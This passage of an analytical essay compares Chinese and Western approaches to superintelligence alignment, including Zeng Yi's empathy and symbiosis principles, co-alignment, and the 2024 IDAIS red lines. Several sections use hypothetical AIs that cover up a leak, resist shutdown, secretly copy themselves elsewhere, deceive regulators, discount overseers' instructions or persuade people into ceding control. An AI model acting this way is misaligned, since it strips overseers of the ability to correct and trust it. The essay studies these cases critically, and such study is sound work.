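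The grids also leave out ways empathy might go wrong in a more capable system. In Zhao's grid, the agent can end its shared distress only by helping. A more capable agent might find it easier to look away, or to paint the other agent green. Tong's measure of empathy treats having more options as always good for people, so it would reward a household robot for opening the gate that keeps a toddler away from the stairs.

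Both methods use the system's own experience as a guide to other people's, which would be a further problem in a superintelligence, though it isn't in a grid agent. Zeng and colleagues invoke the golden rule, "do unto others as you would have them do unto you". A system that didn't mind being paused, copied or deleted could sincerely follow this rule and still be dangerous to people, who do mind such things.

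Tong and colleagues call their work a preliminary exploration. They admit that the environment is too simple and that their mechanism does not require the agent to understand human morality.

### The case against machines with selves

In a 2018 article in the China Computer Federation's journal, Zhou Zhihua argued against pursuing strong AI. He thought a serious researcher who believed such work would succeed had even more reason to avoid it. He prefers what he calls weak AI, which imitates particular human abilities to help people in daily life. In an interview published by Nanjing University, he compared AI researchers to people a century ago who watched birds and wondered about flight. The comparison suits his position because aeroplanes gave people flight without having a bird's mind.

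Zhou prefers weak AI, and at the 2022 forum he worried that self-conscious machines might disobey people. Together, these views amount to an argument that giving AI a self adds danger and little benefit. People want AI for the work it can do, and most of that work does not require a self, but a machine with one might refuse to do it.

Zeng would deny that the benefit is small, since he thinks a machine without a self can never be reliably good. Zhang Bo partly agrees with him. According to Logogram, Zhang has speculated that fully aligning large language models with people would require giving them "self-awareness", but considers this unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence.

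Zhang has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". The Logogram writer thinks that Zhang probably means a combination of coherent long-term goals, situational awareness and the ability to plan strategically, rather than literally inner experience. That reading makes better sense of the warning, since a system that felt pain but had no plans of its own might suffer without being any more dangerous. It also fits the "uncontrollable autonomous consciousness" that worried Liu and colleagues.

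On this reading, Zhang fears independent goals, while Zeng recommends a self-model and empathy. These positions are compatible only if engineers can build a self-model without independent goals emerging, and Zeng and colleagues don't expect that. They write that AGI and superintelligence will ask for privacy, dignity and the right to exist, and that there is "no reasonable logic" by which such systems would keep to conventional human values. They regard this as a reason for people and AI to adapt to each other, but Zhou could cite it as a reason not to start building such systems.

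Wei Yidong (2025), a philosopher at Shanxi University, proposes aiming for a "quasi-minded" AI, between a mindless tool and a conscious machine, that carries out cognitive tasks through a kind of interactive awareness. He thinks this would avoid both the technical barriers and the ethical dilemmas of real consciousness. But the term "quasi-minded" leaves open whether such a system would have its own goals, the question on which Zeng and Zhou disagree.

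### Three imagined machines

An AI could manage a shipping company and care deeply about its 500 employees, whose distress affects it like its own. This AI would satisfy every step of Zeng's argument. But if it learned that a ship was leaking poison near a fishing port, it might conceal the leak to save the employees' jobs. It wouldn't hate the people in the port, but their distress wouldn't affect it.

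Zhao and colleagues recognise that human empathy favours relatives and members of the same group. Their agents also depended on seeing others. When each agent could see only the squares next to it, the number of snowdrifts cleared fell from 8.5 to 6.8. Methods that protect an empathetic system from exploitation may narrow its concern further. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose empathy depends on the relationships they have learned, so that others cannot take advantage of their gifts. That is sensible among equals, but a superintelligence that helped only those who had treated it well would be alarming.

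Zeng's best reply is that outside rules should broaden whom the AI cares about. That is reasonable, but much of the AI's moral behavior would then depend on those rules rather than its empathy. Zhou's advice would not prevent the cover-up either, since a tool without a self could hide the leak just as well if its owners told it to.

The second machine runs a power grid. It has no model of itself and nothing resembling consciousness, and its only goal is to cut costs. One winter it starts cutting off remote villages at night to save money, and people freeze before the engineers notice.

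Some Chinese writers have tied the danger closely to consciousness, but the power grid is evidence against this view because it can get out of control without being conscious. In a 2017 reply to a reader in Wenhui Bao, a Shanghai newspaper, Yu Hai said that the historian Yuval Noah Harari's forecast that inorganic beings would replace people assumed those beings were conscious, and was otherwise "completely invalid". A 2016 article on the People's Forum website was more careful, saying that existing machines could get out of control only in the way that aircraft, dams or nuclear power can. That describes the power grid fairly well, but such failures can still be deadly, as dam failures have killed a great many people.

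Zhou can reply that the engineers will be able to switch the system off once they notice, because a system that cannot represent being switched off cannot try to prevent it. This is an advantage of a machine without a self-model, but not complete protection, since a computer worm has no self-image and can still be very hard to remove. The case also supports Zeng, because the cost-cutting system is a larger version of the agent that broke vats on its way to the goal and left people trapped in the others. It needed some representation of what its actions did to people, but it is less clear whether it also needed a self.

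The third machine runs a factory. It knows that it is an AI, remembers that the company deleted its predecessors, and resents being a tool, but it is also fond of the workers. This is the machine Zhou fears. Empathy may not be enough to make it safe, because people often rebel against those they love. It might refuse orders, or copy itself to another company's computers while taking care not to hurt anyone. A system that behaved the same way without subjective experience would be just as dangerous.

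Zeng proposes treating such a system as a partner, so that it has less to resent. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues instead for a system with no stake in its own survival. Its central proposal is a constraint that stops the system from considering its own existence when it reasons about how to reach a goal. Without a motive to survive, the system would have less reason to deceive the people who might switch it off. The paper also suggests that current models' self-preserving behaviour is mostly a habit learned from human writing, so developers could train it away.

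This would be hard to combine with Zeng's route to empathy. His agents learn that a trapped person needs help because being trapped is bad for the agents too. By the same logic, an AI would learn that people want to live from its own wish to live, which would lead it to resist being switched off. Zeng could avoid the conflict if a system could learn what matters to people without wanting the same things for itself, as language models may already do to some extent. But then his argument would no longer rest on the self.

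### Hinton's maternal care and Bengio's AI without agency

Geoffrey Hinton has come to a view close to Zeng's through different reasoning. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI, because a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. Both men look to the way mammals care for their young, and neither expects people to stay in charge of a superintelligence by force.

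Hinton and Zeng differ over what people would have to do in return. In Hinton's analogy, people are like a baby, who owes its mother nothing, whereas Zeng wants people to change their own values and respect those of AI. Hinton also doesn't need AI to go through Zeng's steps, as long as it cares about people. He has admitted that he doesn't know how to achieve this technically. Zeng's group is ahead of him because it has a mechanism to test, though only on a grid.

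The shipping company's AI is a problem for Hinton too, because mothers usually care most about their own children. A mother also decides when her baby sleeps and what it eats rather than obeying it, so a superintelligence with the same instinct might keep people safe by taking away their decisions.

A Western method closer to Zeng's mechanism is self-other overlap, which trains a language model to make its internal representations of itself and of others more alike. This should make deception harder, because a deceiver has to keep what it knows separate from what its victim believes. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) objects that the method rests mainly on intuition and works only if researchers can correctly identify which internal signals represent the self and which represent others. Making these representations more alike also differs from Zeng's second step, in which the system must first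 learn to tell itself from others.

The "scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues is much closer to Zhou's position. It would answer questions without pursuing goals and have no built-in awareness of its own situation. It could also estimate the chance that an action proposed by another AI system would do harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

| Proposal | Model of itself | Goals of its own | Feeling for others |
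|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng | Required | Expected, and people should adapt to them | Required |
| Zhou Zhihua | Avoid | Avoid | Unnecessary |
| Zhang Bo | Unnecessary | Catastrophic, on Logogram's reading | No stated view |
| Hinton | Not essential | Expected | Required |
| Bengio | Avoid | Avoid | Unnecessary |

Bengio's design would rule out the resentful factory manager, and as a guard it might have warned the engineers about the villages. But it does not prevent people from misusing its answers. A company that wanted to hide a leak could ask an honest scientist AI how best to do it. To refuse, the system would need either some concern for the people in the port or a rule imposed from outside.

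## Symbiosis between people and superintelligence

Zeng Yi wants people to change as well as AI, because he doesn't expect changes to AI alone to make superintelligence safe. His goal is for both to live in what he calls a "sustainable symbiotic society".

The word "symbiosis" comes from biology, where it doesn't always mean that both species benefit. Soares lists four kinds in *Symbiotic Relationships In Environments Of Change*, a thesis on modelling machines on natural relationships. In mutualism both species benefit. In commensalism one benefits and the other is unaffected. In parasitism one benefits at the other's expense, and in amensalism one suffers while the other is unaffected. People who build a road over an anthill have roughly an amensal relationship with the ants. Zeng means mutualism, so he needs a reason to expect it rather than one of the other kinds.

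Some Chinese writers use "symbiosis" more loosely. Li Deyi (2025) describes a "third cognitive revolution" whose core feature is symbiosis and co-creation between human and machine intelligence. Drafting a letter with a chatbot is already something like this, and it doesn't require the chatbot to have interests of its own. Zeng's version is far more demanding, because each side has obligations to the other.

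| Arrangement | Who decides | Example: a superintelligence that runs a city's water supply |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | People | The council orders a lower price, and the system lowers it |
| Coexistence | Each side, about its own affairs | The system keeps a reservoir for its data centres and leaves the city's water alone |
| Symbiosis | Both sides, under shared rules | The system objects that the pipes need repair, and the two settle on a smaller cut |
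| Merger | A combined being | The councillors have joined their minds to the system, so nobody is left to bargain with it |

Xia Yonghong, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, has also proposed moving from "value alignment" to "value symbiosis". In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia bases the idea on two principles, mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Recognition seems to be the important one. Cows on a well-run dairy farm benefit from food, shelter and a vet, but they have no say in how the farmer runs it.

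### What the 2023 principles ask of each side

Zeng, Lu Enmeng and Sun Kang wrote *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* at the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing. It sets out 22 principles for how people and AI should live together: 11 for AGI and superintelligence, six for people, and five for both.

None of the principles gives rights to today's AI, which the drafters call "machine intelligence" and regard as a lifeless tool. The drafters define AGI by its abilities, then state that AGI and superintelligence "have life". They don't explain why a system with those abilities would be alive. If a highly capable system turned out to be lifeless, people who followed the principles would have duties to a tool.

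The society they imagine has at least nine forms of life: humans, animals, plants, AGI, superintelligence, artificial animals, artificial plants, people with technologically enhanced intelligence, and "digital humans", which are copies of human minds running on computers. The table lists the main duties of AI alongside those of people.

| Subject | AGI and superintelligence should | People should |
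|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Match or surpass people in empathy and altruism | Not do to other life what they would not want it to do to them |
| Safety | Neither harm people nor stand by while they come to harm, provided this does not endanger human society | Check and verify the systems they create |
| Privacy | Not use or share private information without explicit consent | Respect AI's privacy, as long as the AI poses no actual challenge to human safety |
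| Survival | Protect their own existence without endangering other intelligent beings, unless they break the law and a legal decision goes against them | Not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups for human benefit, unless these pose an extreme existential risk |
| Law | Comply with laws and other constraints | Write new laws for a society with several kinds of member |

The principles on safety and survival resemble two of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Asimov's robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, and must protect themselves when this does not conflict with their other duties. Asimov also required robots to obey human orders, but Zeng, Lu and Sun include no such principle. Their AGI must obey the law, respect people's choices and follow human ethics as far as possible, so it can still refuse an operator's orders.

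Suppose the city council wants to replace its water system with a cheaper one. The old system has broken no law and endangers nobody, so under the principle on survival it should protect its own existence. The principle for people covers AGI and superintelligence only as groups, so the council can probably switch off one system without violating that principle. The council and the system could each follow their own principles and still be in conflict.

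The drafters want people and superintelligence to reconcile conflicting interests through empathy and altruism. That might produce a decent compromise, such as storing an old system instead of deleting it. It might also fail, and a system could then protect itself, without endangering anyone, by secretly copying itself to computers in another city. Developers would normally treat that as a serious safety failure, but if the law did not forbid it, it is hard to say which of the 22 principles it would break.

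The golden rule, as addressed to people, creates a problem for alignment. Most people would object strongly if an AI rewrote their values without their consent. If they shouldn't do to AGI what they wouldn't want it to do to them, they shouldn't retrain an AGI against its will, even though retraining is how developers correct bad goals. The exception for privacy has a similar problem, because developers may need to look inside a system to find out whether it poses any challenge to human safety.

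Zeng, Lu and Sun are confident that symbiosis between people and superintelligence can work. They reason that a superintelligence would surpass people in every cognitive ability, including social intelligence, and so would probably far surpass them in empathy and altruism too. This argument treats caring about people as a skill, but a swindler can be very good at reading people without caring about them.

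They also argue that if people cannot live in harmony with the animals and plants around them, new and more intelligent beings are less likely to live in harmony with people. This is plausible for a system that learns its values from human records, which contain plenty of justifications for the strong using the weak. But the drafters' own standard for animals allows "humane and sustainable exploitation", and many people would find it frightening if a superintelligence treated them that way.

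### Why outside supervision is not enough

Two years later, Zeng's group turned the principles into a research programme. In *Redefining Superalignment*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence needs both "external oversight" and "intrinsic proactive alignment". The paper has also circulated as *Super Co-alignment*, the version whose argument for a machine self appears above. Zeng and colleagues first posted it on 24 April 2025 and had posted a fifth version by 28 June. It is a proposal and reports no new experiments.

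Besides the worry that an AI would obey signals it did not understand, the researchers give several reasons why supervision would fail:

- **People cannot judge the work.** Human feedback would be too poor to improve a system that knows more than the people rating it.
- **Weak supervisors are easy to fool.** A strong model might deceive a weaker one in ways that the weaker one cannot detect.
- **The target might be wrong.** Developers choose an objective in advance, and if they choose badly, or something tampers with it, a superintelligence would magnify the damage.
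- **The target moves.** Human values differ between cultures and change over time, so a system fixed to the values of one year would gradually fall out of step.

The first two are the strongest, and most researchers who work on supervising superhuman systems would accept them as problems. Zeng and colleagues go too far when they call the signals from people or AI "the ceiling of alignment". They themselves cite the OpenAI experiment with a GPT-2-level supervisor, which suggests that a student can surpass its teacher, at least in ability.

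### Oversight from outside

The external half has two parts, one of which Zeng and colleagues call "explainable autonomous alignment". Automated tests would measure a system's values along many dimensions, find where they depart from human values, and trace each departure to its cause. People would make the final decision about what to correct.

For example, this process could apply to an AI that assigns home-care nurses in a large city. Tests with thousands of imaginary patients show that people living alone get fewer visits. Diagnostic tools trace this to training that rewarded visits per hour, because people who live alone tend to talk for longer, which makes their visits longer. City officials decide that this is unfair, and engineers change the reward. Without the diagnosis, the engineers might have only added a quota for people living alone, and the system would have neglected another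 group of talkative patients.

The other part, "dynamic iterative alignment", is meant to keep the system up to date. Developers would set several levels of safeguard for different stages of AI and keep adding data on human ethics and social norms. The AI would also learn to track and predict moral change. In the nursing example, people in the city might come to think that patients should be free to refuse visits, and the system would have to recognise this and stop counting refusals as failures.

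Zeng and colleagues also want the AI to correct its supervisors by allowing for biases in their strategies. This is useful if an official keeps approving unfair schedules because he is tired. It is also dangerous, because a system that can discount an instruction as biased could ignore any instruction on the same grounds. The paper keeps the "ultimate decision" with people but gives no rule for what happens when the AI judges that decision to be biased.

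The researchers' statements about red lines conflict in a similar way. They write that oversight provides "inviolable red lines", but elsewhere they call for the "autonomous reconstruction" of red lines and expect AI to rebuild its safety boundaries through its own reasoning. They may mean that people would fix a few lines forever and let the system adjust the rest, but they don't say so or list which lines would be in each group.

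### Motives from inside

The intrinsic half is the programme of self-awareness and empathy that Zeng's laboratory has begun to test in simulated agents. The paper also explains why both halves are needed. Without inner motives, a system might obey a rule against hurting patients without any idea of what hurts them. But a system guided only by inner motives would have trouble when values conflict. If two patients need the only free nurse, empathy gives the system reason to help both, and Zeng and colleagues concede that a machine's own standard of justice often would not match the choice people would want. People would therefore set the priorities, and empathy would let the system understand their purpose.

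In an interview with Peng Fei of People's Daily, excerpts of which China Daily published in February 2026, Zeng repeated the case for inner motives and said that training with human feedback would probably not work on a superintelligence. His long-term plan depends on a machine that develops morality by itself, which he called "an ideal vision". He also recommended slowing down to lay a foundation for safety.

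### How values are meant to change together

In the paper's account, an AI would first learn human values. Once it reached the level of AGI, it would be able and willing to improve on a human-centred value system, and it would ask for rights. People would revise their own values in response, and people and AI would then write new ones together. Zeng and colleagues expect this process to take generations. They think today's AI has no part in it because it lacks the ability to design values.

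The superintelligence they hope for would remain "fundamentally human-centric", respect people, and learn morality from human societies while discarding human "biases and selfishness". Much depends on what counts as bias or selfishness. For example, parents usually spend more on their own children than on strangers' children who need the money more, which most parents would see as love but a superintelligence could see as selfish.

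Zeng has said in slides that getting AI to align with human values is easier than getting people to align with the future, because AI can adapt quickly and human minds evolve slowly. This is awkward for his own proposal, because Zeng and colleagues write that failure on either side means overall failure. If AI had an 80 per cent chance of coming to hold suitable values, and people had an independent 50 per cent chance of adapting in time, the chance of harmony would be at most 40 per cent. A developer would have an easier task if they could build a superintelligence that kept people safe whether or not people changed.

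Zeng thinks such a superintelligence is unlikely because he does not expect AGI to keep conventional human values. The paper gives little argument for this beyond saying that very intelligent systems would be able and willing to change. If almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, a superintelligence could hold conventional human values as firmly as any others.

The table shows how much of the programme anyone had built or tested.

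| Part of the proposal | Evidence in or cited by the paper |
|---|---|
| Empathy that leads to altruism | Two studies of simple simulated agents |
| Automated tests of an AI's values | Existing methods in which models attack or criticise other models |
| Diagnosis of why values went wrong | A proposal, with no working design |
| AI that follows moral change | ProgressGym, a 2024 project on learning from the history of moral progress |
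| Inner motives and oversight working together | A proposal, with no experiment |
| People and AGI writing values together | None, and nobody can test it before AGI exists |

The programme has not tested any of the features that would make it "co-alignment". The agents in the grid studies adapted to the people they rescued, but nobody studied whether people could or should adapt to the agents.

### OpenAI's programme and the Beijing laboratory

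The paper's title refers to "superalignment", a term that OpenAI made popular. In July 2023 the company announced a team by that name, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years. The team's central question was how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. Much of its early research, including the experiment with a GPT-2-level supervisor, was about whether weaker models could supervise stronger ones.

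| | OpenAI, 2023 | Zeng and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | AI follows human intentions | People and AI share values that both helped to write |
| Who has to change | AI | AI and people |
| Main source of safety | Better supervision | Supervision and the AI's own concern for others |
| Time allowed | Four years | Generations |
| Evidence | Experiments on large language models | Experiments on small simulated agents |

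OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left the company. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups. The team's end is therefore better evidence of the company's priorities than of whether weak models can supervise strong ones, and Zeng and colleagues don't use it as evidence against the method. Researchers elsewhere have continued the work, and the paper lists several extensions from 2024.

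A public institution supports the co-alignment programme. Ten of the paper's 16 authors list the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment as an affiliation, and a Beijing city science project funded the work. According to the laboratory's *Laboratory Profile*, which gives its English name as the Beijing Key Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Superalignment, the Institute of Automation leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as founding partners. The laboratory has more than 50 researchers in fields that include AI, brain science, psychology and ethics. In March 2025 it joined six other Beijing laboratories in a city network for AI safety and governance.

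One of the laboratory's research goals is to combine "external supervision alignment with internal mechanism alignment", which is also how the paper is structured. It also wants to develop a "Beijing Approach" to superalignment and guide superintelligence towards "harmonious coexistence with humanity". But its published goals include nothing on rights for AI or on changing human values, and they repeatedly use the official language of safe and controllable development. The city may be funding the oversight and the brain-inspired science, but not the bargain that Zeng wants people to strike with AGI. The laboratory's goals are close enough to ordinary alignment research that an official could support them without taking a position on whether a machine can be alive.

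### Huang Tiejun's guardian

According to Logogram, Huang Tiejun has described the "core mission" of AGI as being the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation. As guardian, it would help people deal with climate change and go beyond the limits of the human body. As expander, it would move into space while people "watch over" the Earth.

The expander resembles coexistence because people and machines would largely live in different places. That could reduce conflict, since a machine with the resources of the solar system has less need for farmland. But it would not rule out conflict, because the Earth is the easiest place to start building, and an AI in space could still decide to use the planet.

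The guardian is closer to Zeng's symbiosis but leaves out the mutual duties. A court can remove a child's guardian for neglecting the child or misusing the child's money. Logogram mentions no equivalent in Huang's scheme, and it is hard to see what could play the court's role for a machine stronger than every human institution. Zeng makes AGI subject to law, but enforcing that law raises the same problem.

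In his 2015 essay Huang went further, hoping that humanity would transcend its physical limits and merge into the "even more magnificent" evolution of the super brain. A merger would make the controllers part of the machine, so the question would no longer be how to control it but which part made the decisions. If a thousand people joined their minds to a system that did nearly all the thinking, the combined being might keep their memories but pursue the machine's goals. People who declined to merge would also face a superintelligence that had little in common with them. Zeng, Lu and Sun allow for a kind of merger, since the AGI they envision would help people become augmented or digital, but only when people explicitly need it.

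Huang thinks about intelligence in terms of evolution, which partly explains why merger appeals to him. In a 2026 interview with the Chinese outlet The Intellectual, translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he compared the way abilities emerge in large models to the evolution of life. He said that AGI already existed to some extent if the term meant general ability, but that whether any system had self-awareness was an open question. He also said that people did not need to understand the principles behind such systems before building them, just as the Wright brothers flew before anyone had worked out the theory of flight.

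Building first and understanding later is hard to combine with the role of guardian. The Wright brothers could crash and try again, and the people on the ground were mostly safe. With a guardian of civilisation, there might be no second attempt. In 2021 Huang, Gao Wen and others wanted interpretable models and strict limits on an AGI's basic values, as Liu and colleagues wrote. Huang may still want both, since he said in the interview only that understanding should not be a precondition. But if developers build first, people would depend for some time on a guardian whose motives they could not understand.

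### What would count as misalignment?

If human values may change along with AI, it becomes hard to tell success from failure. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100 for how much of public life people should hand over to AI, people might start at 20 and an AI at 80. The gap of 60 would shrink to 10 if the AI moved to 30, but also if people moved to 70. A test that measured only the gap would give both outcomes the same score, although in the first the AI adapted to people and in the second it may have talked them into giving up control.

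Ordinary alignment has a milder form of this problem, because human values have always changed and a recommendation system can change its users' tastes. But a developer who aims at fixed human values can call it a failure when the AI shifts them, whereas Zeng's plan includes some shift.

Under the 2023 principles, more intelligent beings must not fool less intelligent ones or take away their freedom to choose and develop, and AI must respect human values and autonomy. Changing human values through lies or coercion would break these rules. Honest persuasion by an AI far better at arguing than any person is a harder case, because it could lead people step by step to a view they would have rejected at the start, without a single false statement.

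Zeng and colleagues don't offer a way to distinguish a legitimate change from that one. A workable test would probably have to look at how the change happened. For example, researchers could compare communities that use advanced AI with communities that don't, or delay any irreversible transfer of power for a generation so that people could change their minds. Neither test would be perfect, but each would give people grounds to say that co-alignment had gone wrong.

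### Why would a stronger party keep the bargain?

Wang and Ma, two philosophers at Xiamen University, use evolutionary theory and game theory in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* to argue that people and AI could form a harmonious society. Game theory offers a good explanation of why selfish parties cooperate. Suppose two sides each gain 5 a year by cooperating. If one cheats, it gains 8 in the first year, but the other retaliates and the cheat gets only 2 a year afterwards. Over ten years, a side gains 50 by cooperating and 26 by cheating, so even a selfish side should cooperate.

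This argument depends on the weaker side being able to retaliate. If a superintelligence could make retaliation impossible, it might gain 8 every year, or 80 over the ten years, and cheating would gain it more than cooperating. The argument is therefore strongest for AI about as powerful as people and weakest for superintelligence. Several superintelligences might keep one another in check, but that would protect people only if at least one of them had a reason to side with people.

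Mutualism in nature has the same limit. People would be ill without the gut bacteria that help them digest food, but nothing in biology requires one partner to continue such an arrangement once it can do without the other. People might be useful to an early AGI because they run the power stations and chip factories, but a superintelligence with good enough robots would not need them for that.

Zeng in effect replies that a superintelligence should keep the bargain because it cares about people, and would do so even when it gained nothing. This is the right kind of answer, because concern for others can survive a change in the balance of power, while a self-interested reason to cooperate often cannot. But the answer depends entirely on the claim that developers can build such concern into a machine early and that it will last. The bargain itself adds little protection, because an AI that cares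 will probably treat people well without one, and the 22 principles would not restrain an AI that doesn't.

Respectful treatment might still help a little. An AGI that expected people to delete it would have more reason to deceive them than one that expected a fair hearing. Zeng and colleagues write that AGI and superintelligence would have "good reasons" to live in harmony with people if people managed to design shared values with AI, but that there is "no guarantee" they will. Symbiosis is therefore a hope about how a superintelligence would behave, and people would still need a way to stop one that behaved differently.

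### Who speaks for humanity?

Zeng, Lu and Sun want people, augmented people, digital humans, AGI and superintelligence to help write the rules of the symbiotic society. They don't explain who would represent each group, how they would vote, or what would happen if they could not agree. Three researchers at one centre in Beijing drafted the first version, and they say it is open to improvement by institutions and scholars around the world.

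The number of AI copies alone would make voting difficult. In a city of 1 million residents and one AGI running as 2 million copies, the AGI would have two-thirds of the votes if each resident and each copy had one. If all the copies shared one vote, the city would not be treating them as separate members, and the principles forbid discrimination based on the form of someone's intelligence. Digital humans raise the same question, because a rich person could pay for a thousand copies of himself. People could reserve a veto for themselves, but that would be closer to command than symbiosis.

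There is also no single human party to the bargain. Governments disagree about what rights people have, and they would hardly find it easier to agree on the rights of machines. A company that owned the first AGI would have an interest in deciding what the AGI could ask for, and might claim for its own convenience that its product had a right not to be switched off. In the People's Daily interview, Zeng called for an international body to coordinate AI governance and said that making superintelligence safe for everyone would need global cooperation. Such a body could set standards for developers, but neither the principles nor the co-alignment paper says whether it could also concede rights to a superintelligence on behalf of 8 billion people, many of whom would want no superintelligence at all.

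## The scientists' red lines of 2024 and the dialogues around them

In March 2024, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a group of Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five "red lines", things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The series has produced five joint statements since 2023.

### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, dates it to 18–20 October. Two of the four conveners, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, came from Tsinghua. The others were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

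The joint statement came out on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Four of its nineteen signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

The signatories thought AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades, partly because future systems might escape human control altogether. They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also wanted red lines that, if crossed, would require operators to immediately shut down the system and every copy of it. Governments would work together to make sure this remained possible. Developers of the most advanced models would have to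 convince regulators during training, not only before release, that their systems would not cross the lines.

They did not say what the lines were. That was left for Beijing.

### Who signed in Beijing

The second meeting was on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), a press release from the American nonprofit FAR.AI, BAAI and the Safe AI Forum hosted it. The release adds that the Safe AI Forum runs the dialogues and was then a FAR.AI project.

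IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists about two dozen signatories of the statement, more than half of whom worked in China. Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, six of the ten main figures in the Chinese debate, all signed. So did several people from Chinese business, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI. The Western signatories, none of whom came from an American AI company, included Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

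On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of 01.AI. The press release describes the officials as enthusiastic but doesn't name any of them, and the organisers had reason to present the meeting favourably. Still, a former vice minister had signed the statement and a state-controlled laboratory had hosted the event, so officials probably did not consider the subject off limits.

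Ord told Silicon UK that there had been "remarkable agreement" about the lines that humanity must never cross. This may be partly because the list does not mention mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, on which a Chinese former diplomat and a Berkeley professor might have found it harder to agree.

### The five lines

The five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) all begin "No AI system should", except the one on weapons, which uses the plural "systems". Where the table says "an ability", the statement continues with "be able to".

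| Red line | What it forbids | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | An ability | "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | Actions | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | An effect | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the biological or chemical weapons convention |
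| Cyberattacks | An ability | "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | An ability | "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand its likelihood or capability to cross" the other four lines |

The difference between an ability and an action matters in practice. A system that could carry out a ruinous cyberattack by itself would cross the line even if it never attacked anyone. A system that could seize power would not cross the line on power until it tried to, and by then it might be too late to stop it. The word "unduly" is also open to interpretation. An assistant that asks to read its user's calendar gains a little influence, which is presumably acceptable, but somebody would have to decide when such requests became excessive.

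The line on deception is meant to protect the other four, because a regulator cannot test for a dangerous ability that a system successfully hides. But it is the hardest of the five to enforce. A system crosses it if it is able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators, the people who are supposed to notice. Interpretability tools might overcome this problem. Without them, a regulator would catch a system using this ability only if the system made a mistake.

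The signatories also said how they wanted governments to enforce the lines:

- **Governance.** Countries should immediately start registering models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability. National rules should meet a common global standard, with an international audit to check them, and countries that fell short should lose access to global markets. In time, international institutions should have powers of enforcement.
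- **Measurement.** Researchers should turn the lines into practical tests before there is a real risk that a system will cross them. The burden of proof should lie with developers, who could meet it with rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.
- **Technical work.** Scientists should build a stronger international network, with visiting researchers and conferences. AI developers and government funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, the same share that the Ditchley signatories had asked for.

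The market rule is tougher than it looks, because a careful company could lose its foreign customers if its own government had weak rules. That would give the company a strong motive to lobby for better ones. But the three kinds of proof are very unequal. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one, and nobody can yet prove that absence mathematically for a large language model.

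The Beijing statement omits the Ditchley rule that a system and all its copies must be switched off at once. Its signatories wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", a much weaker measure. By March 2024, then, the scientists had listed red lines but no longer spelled out what should happen when a system crossed one.

### A laboratory that lets its models do the research

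The red line on replication and improvement was easy to apply when people did nearly all AI research. It is much harder to apply to a laboratory whose models write most of the training code and choose and run many of the experiments. The director might have signed a policy permitting all this without anyone approving individual experiments, and each model might help build a better successor.

The signatories wrote that the line covers exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so the director could not argue that a successor is exempt because it is a different system.

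He would have a better case on approval, because his policy is explicit and covers the kind of work the models do. But it is hard to say that he has approved a particular change to the training method if he has never heard of it and might not understand it. Requiring approval for each change would not help much either. If the models proposed 1,000 changes a week and a reviewer spent two minutes on each, one person could do it in about 33 hours. At 20,000 changes, it would take about 17 people working full time, and two minutes would often be too short to tell a good idea from a dangerous one.

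The word "assistance" causes the director the most difficulty, because the signatories required it as well as approval. If paying for the chips and electricity counts as assistance, every laboratory provides it and none could ever cross the line for lack of it. If assistance means that people contribute to the research itself, the laboratory crosses the line once its models can do all the research. The second reading is more sensible, because the first would make the word pointless and the line's heading refers to *autonomous* improvement.

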